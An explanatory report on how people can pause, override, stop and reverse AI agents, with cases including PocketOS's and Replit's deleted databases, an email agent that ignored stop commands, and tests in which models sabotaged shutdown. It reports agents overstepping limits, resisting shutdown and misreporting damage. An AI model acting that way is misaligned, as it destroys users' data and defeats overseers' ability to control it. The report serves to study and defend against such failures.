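| Narrow permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs | Remove its access to other customers' files |
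| Pause | The risk is above the threshold or the cause is unknown | Hold the payment and any others in the queue |
| Take over | A person has information or skill that the agent lacks | Negotiate with the repair company by phone |
| Reverse | A wrong action has already run and a remedy exists | Recall the bank transfer |
| Shut down | The agent evades refusals, or the harm is spreading | End the run and cancel the agent's credentials |

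A person may need several of these interventions at once. Recalling a transfer does little good if the agent is about to send it again, so the reviewer should pause the agent before reversing its work.

A refusal should also make clear how much it covers. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding any action that needs the password. An agent told only not to read the file may reasonably look for the password elsewhere. For the same reason, an insurer's employee who rejects a bank transfer because the claim looks fraudulent should tell the agent not to pay the claim by any method.

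IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require a halt until someone has looked at them. For a catastrophic failure, the organisation should be ready to terminate the agent and have a fallback. At the insurer, the fallback is having enough employees who can still process claims by hand.

### Three actions blocked inside Anthropic

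Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode blocked during the company's own work. In all three, the agent apparently had the technical ability to act but was going beyond what the user wanted.

In the first case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Publishing could have done serious harm, because strangers can copy a public document before anyone removes it, while waiting for the drive to work would probably have done little harm. Even a small chance that the report was confidential justified stopping Claude. Its goal was legitimate, so the best response was to redirect it to another internal location rather than shut it down.

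In the second case, Claude tried during a long session to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Here a person should pause the whole run, since refusing only the command to stop the processes could leave the deletions in the queue. They should then find out which processes Claude meant to stop and whose they were. If some were faulty, an engineer could stop just those by hand.

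In the third case, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the cloud account. The role plainly exceeded the request, so nobody needed to estimate a probability. The right response was to narrow the permission to read-only billing access. If Claude had already granted the role, someone would have had to revoke it and check whether anyone had used it.

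Anthropic reports that in each case Claude either found a safer approach or checked with the user. The company chose these examples for a product announcement, so they illustrate good blocks but don't show how often auto mode makes them.

### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

Many people should be able to pause an agent, because a short pause usually does little damage. Fewer should be able to replace its decisions or shut it down, since those choices require more knowledge and can do more harm. At the insurer, any claims employee might pause a payment, a senior assessor might change the amount, and a named duty manager might shut the agent down. IMDA recommends that the system deny the action by default if nobody with authority can be reached.

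Formal authority to override a system does not ensure that people can use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were officially allowed to override it. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

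People may also fail to intervene when anyone could. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The insurer should therefore have employees practise pausing the agent and tell them they won't be blamed for a reasonable false alarm.

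Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. The true share is probably lower, because a problem that someone stops early is less likely to be reported. Where stopping the system had been possible in principle, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for agents.

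Whoever intervenes should record what prompted them, what they knew at the time and how much they meant to forbid. They should also save the state of the work, including completed, unfinished and queued actions. Otherwise, the next person may restart the agent without knowing that it has already paid half of the claims in a batch. None of the 40 laws and other governance documents that Perez examined gave a complete account of what to preserve or when a system may resume.

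When to restart an agent depends on why it was stopped. If the insurer paused payments because the bank's system was down, the agent can resume automatically once the system works again. If the agent misread an estimate, someone should find the cause and test the correction before it restarts. Herrmann suggests treating repeated interventions of the same kind as a sign that the system needs a permanent change. For example, if an employee corrects a misplaced decimal point every day, someone should fix the system so that the error stops occurring.

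The insurer can also use the threshold for stopping to decide how much evidence is enough to restore autonomy. Suppose a person reviews every decision after the restart. If the threshold is 2%, about 150 consecutive error-free decisions would be reasonable evidence, at the usual 95% level, that the error rate is below the threshold. For a threshold of 17%, 17 would be enough. For the $48,000 payments, the insurer would need more than 3,000, so it should probably always require a person to approve large payments. These figures assume that the reviewer notices errors and that future claims resemble the ones reviewed.

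Autonomy can return in stages. The insurer might first let the agent pay claims under $500, then raise the limit as the evidence accumulates. A new model or a wider set of tools should prompt a fresh review.

### Where the three views still disagree

Supporters of all three views could accept the same rule and still respond differently to one action. On the approval view, a person should have decided whether to publish Anthropic's report before the agent tried to, even if the risk seemed tiny. On the exceptions view, the episode went as it should, since the automated check stopped the action and prompted the user. On the organisational view, the company should ask why an agent working on internal reports could post to a public site at all.

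They also differ over whose losses to count. Suppose the insurer's agent is about to reject a valid-looking claim for $4,800, with a 2% chance that the rejection is wrong. A review would cost $40. If the insurer counts the customer's full loss, the threshold for review is 0.8%, so a person should look at the claim. If it counts only its own expected loss from a complaint, perhaps $50, the threshold is 44%, so the rejection goes out unreviewed.

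A supporter of the exceptions view could accept either result, depending on who sets the figures. On the organisational view, the law should make the insurer count the customer's loss. On the approval view, the customer should get a human decision whatever the calculation shows.

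## Whether an agent can be stopped in time and its actions undone

The right to override an agent is of little use if the agent does permanent damage before it is stopped. To stop an agent, someone or something has to detect the problem, decide to act and send a command, and the command then has to take effect.

Suppose a fault makes the insurer's agent overpay every claim, and it pays three claims a minute. An employee notices after five minutes, takes three more to decide what to do, and spends another minute logging in and pressing stop. The agent then takes a minute to finish what it has started. In those ten minutes it makes 30 wrong payments. An automated alert within ten seconds would cut that to about 15. If the bank held every payment for an hour, the insurer could cancel all 30.

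The insurer can therefore stop the agent sooner or delay when its actions become final. Stopping the agent sooner may not help if a single action can do the damage.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customer records. It lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

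By Crane's account, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. A single call to Railway took nine seconds to delete the live database and, as far as Crane could tell, its backups.

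Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its instructions prohibited destructive version-control commands unless the user requested them, but this didn't prevent the deletion. When Crane asked why it had happened, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Models write such explanations afterwards, so the agent's account is weak evidence of what went wrong.

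Crane contacted Railway's executives on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, he still didn't know whether they could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup, but when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies confirmed the data was recovered. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

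Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says that tokens with narrower access existed and that the token in question had the widest access possible, but he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

### What could have prevented the loss

Someone watching the agent would have had nine seconds at most to read the command, understand it and react. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took a median of 16 seconds on even the shortest prompt. The command also identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so it didn't show that this was the live database. Closing Cursor after it had sent the request probably wouldn't have stopped the deletion, which ran on Railway's servers.

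Other controls could have worked, because they don't depend on a person's reactions.

- **Narrower access.** A token that could only manage domains would have made the deletion impossible. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's own tokens limit access by account, workspace, project or environment. If Crane's token had covered only the live project, it might still have been able to delete the live data. Crane therefore wants tokens that also limit the type of action.
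- **A confirmation that the agent can't complete.** Crane suggests having a person type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message. This would give them time to think, but they would still need to know what the volume held.
- **Delayed deletion.** Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older route that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too. With it, Crane could have waited the full 30 hours and still cancelled the deletion.
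- **Separate backups.** These don't prevent a deletion, but they limit what it destroys. They also need a tested recovery procedure, since PocketOS's customers lost a day's normal business while a usable copy existed.

Railway or PocketOS would have had to set up each of these beforehand. That supports the organisational view, although a well-designed confirmation would also satisfy supporters of the approval view.

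### A freeze that did not hold

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, had lost a database while testing Replit's coding agent. Replit's service lets people build software by describing it. According to Fortune, Lemkin reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable.

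Lemkin concluded that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. If he was right, a freeze depended on the agent's compliance. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his complaint that on 20 July the agent broke another freeze within seconds.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't roll it back. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. After a loss, the user should therefore check the recovery tools or ask the hosting company instead of relying on the agent's account of the damage.

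Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is a stronger protection than a freeze because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions.

### Ways to stop a running agent

A stop button like the one the EU's AI Act requires could trigger any of several mechanisms, and each can leave something running.

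| Method | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the agent to stop | Further steps, if the agent reads the instruction and complies | The current tool call, or the whole task if the agent ignores the instruction |
| End the agent's process | Its reasoning and any new tool calls | Commands it started separately, jobs on other computers and requests already sent |
| Revoke its credentials | New actions that need those credentials | Work on local files, requests already accepted and access through other credentials |
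| Cut its network access | New contact with outside services | Local programs and work that outside services have already begun |
| Halt linked agents | New steps by every agent that the command reaches | Agents that the command misses and any use of a wrong result outside the group |

Telling an agent to stop is the gentlest method and the least reliable. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email inbox. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that the agent deleted messages while ignoring the stop commands she sent from her phone. She had to run to the host computer and end the agent there, which worked because it didn't require the agent's cooperation. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction to seek approval when it shortened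 its record of the conversation.

Even a cancel command from the surrounding software may work only if the running program complies, and only killing the process forces it to stop. *Airlock* (2026) examined the controls in common agent frameworks and found that most can only request a stop once work is under way. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents can cancel some tools at their next pause but leaves others running. Under MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, the program that receives a cancel request may ignore it.

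*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends stopping a tool by ending the whole group of processes it has started, and accepting the loss of partial work. The harness should also withdraw any open approval requests. Otherwise, after an insurance employee stops the agent, a colleague could still approve a pending payment.

A stop can also fail because of timing. If the harness checks for a stop only once per step, another tool call may start before the next check, so checking before every call is safer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a run that left its command running because of when the stop arrived during start-up. It recommends testing stops at every phase of a run and repeating the most timing-sensitive tests thirty times.

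Revoking credentials works even if the agent is running on a computer that nobody can reach, but the organisation has to revoke every credential the agent could have found, not just those it was given. PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had intended for it. Cutting the network blocks the agent's access to all outside services at once, but it doesn't protect local files and may also cut off the monitor that shows what the agent is doing.

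Stopping one agent may not be enough if others have already used its output. Suppose an insurer uses one agent to read repair estimates, a second to pay claims and a third to update the accounts. If the first passes on $48,000 instead of $4,800, halting it won't stop the second from paying the wrong amount. *Airlock* found that none of the built-in controls in the agent frameworks it examined could identify which agents had received a bad output.

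*Airlock* proposes isolating the affected agents and letting the rest continue. In stress tests with 63 agents, the median time from an alert to the first decision was under half a second, but the slowest took more than 14 seconds. These figures exclude the time needed to detect the problem, which could be much longer.

### When a model resists a stop instruction

Some models have resisted or worked around stop instructions in tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks and logs of real development work, and analysed the reasons agents gave for failing to comply, one of which was that they were prioritising the task. Perez cites research on thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

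These test results don't show how often agents resist in ordinary use. *ShutdownMod* also points out that an agent may be unable to verify who sent a stop message. A refusal could reflect doubt about the sender as well as unwillingness to stop. An attacker could easily disrupt an agent that obeyed every such message.

Perez points out that a model's refusal to shut down has no effect by itself, because other software has to carry out the actions the model proposes. This is a good reason to put the stop control in that software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that developers build controls outside the agent's reasoning that the agent can't tamper with. These controls should range from slowing the agent down to isolating or terminating it. Whoever runs the agent's environment should also be responsible for reversing the agent's effects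 when necessary.

### How often people recover damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides the broadest evidence on recovery. It draws on 290 public reports about 13 agent products, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of possible attacks, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

Among the incidents and attacks, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and the other 17% were leaks of secrets. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, the results were:

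| Recovery | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Easy | 31% |
| Possible with substantial effort | 29% |
| Some data permanently lost | 17% |
| All affected data permanently lost | 23% |

Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that contained this information, but often too late to prevent a permanent loss. Agents were much less likely to recognise the damage. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

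Approval prompts hadn't prevented more of this, partly because many of the agents could act without asking and some prompts didn't show what a command would do. Some users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. Written instructions often failed too. In 56 reports, the model either ignored an instruction or no longer had it in its working memory.

These percentages don't measure how likely a company's own agent is to destroy files. People are more likely to report a dramatic loss than one they quickly repaired, and nobody knows how many sessions went well. An AI agent also labelled most of the reports, although the researchers reviewed its work.

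### Making actions reversible

The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a staging area. The agent sees the edited files and can keep working, but the originals stay intact until the user accepts the changes. The agent can't accept them itself. The user can review the combined result once instead of approving each command, and can discard it if something is wrong.

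YoloFS also takes a snapshot, a record of the files at one moment, after each command. If a command deletes the wrong folder, the agent can see that and restore the previous snapshot. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less input from the user.

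YoloFS can't undo what happens outside the file system, so it couldn't have restored PocketOS's database on Railway. However, it can require permission before an agent reads a sensitive file. If that rule had covered the file with the token, the agent would have had to ask before reading it. Preventing access matters most for secrets, because restoring a snapshot doesn't undo the leak of a password.

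Other tools take snapshots of more than files. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, lets an agent save its working session, try one fix, then restore the session and try another. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that include the code, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases. Saving these together helps avoid mismatches, such as old code reading a newer database.

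Database transactions offer another form of protection by grouping changes so that either all take effect or none do. The insurer's agent could mark a claim as paid, adjust the budget and create the payment record in one transaction. If a check found the wrong amount before the transaction finished, the database could cancel all three changes. Once it had finished, the insurer would need a second transaction to correct the first. The correction could fix the accounts, but it couldn't force a customer to return money they had already spent.

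Restoring old data can also create new errors. Suppose the insurer restores its database to 9:00, but the bank has sent 30 payments since then. The restored database will show those claims as unpaid, and the agent may pay them again. Similarly, after PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, newer customers were missing from the database but the payment company was still billing them. The insurer should therefore keep the agent paused until someone has compared the restored records with the bank's.

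Backups protect against more kinds of failure than snapshots do, provided the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete them. The insurer should keep at least one copy under a separate account. It should also practise restoring that copy, measure how long it takes, and check how much recent work would be missing.

### Trading limits and kill switches

Stock markets have dealt with fast automated errors for longer than the makers of AI agents have. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty program traded for 45 minutes, according to an order by the US markets regulator, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

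When Knight installed new trading software, a technician missed one of its eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after filling the customers' requests. While processing 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades and left Knight with billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

Knight could have detected the problem before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the underlying error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw large positions building up. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and lagged when trading was heavy.

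Knight had no clear procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

An automatic limit could have taken effect much sooner. The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have reached its limit in less than a second.

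US rules already required automatic limits before the loss, and the SEC found that Knight had violated those rules. Afterwards, regulators and exchanges turned to kill switches, which cut a firm off from the market. Markets Media's *Exchanges bank on kill switches to prevent future trading Knightmares* describes them as a key outcome of an SEC meeting that October. By 2014, Nasdaq was planning one that would act when a firm exceeded preset limits, according to Better Markets' *Nasdaq to roll out 'kill switch' to help catch trading errors* (2014).

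The SEC's *Proposed Rule Change To Adopt a Kill Switch for NOM* (2015) describes a kill switch that Nasdaq proposed for its options market, with features that would also suit agents. It lets a firm cancel its open orders and block new ones even if the firm's own systems have failed. The firm can't resume until it speaks to the exchange and the exchange's staff restore its access. But the switch can't undo trades, and incoming orders that the exchange received before the kill command can still trade against the firm's open orders.

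The insurer could copy this arrangement by having its bank enforce a daily payment limit and refuse further payments until a named manager calls. The bank's control would work even if the agent ignored an instruction or the insurer's own stop button failed.

The comparison works less well for agents that do many kinds of work. A trading limit can cap the number and dollar value of orders, but PocketOS lost its database through one valid request, which no limit on the number of actions would have caught. A firm's orders on a market also all go through one exchange, while an agent may use an email provider, a bank and a hosting company that have no shared stop control. Knight could sell its unwanted shares, although at an enormous loss, but a company whose agent has emailed a confidential file to a stranger can't undo the disclosure.
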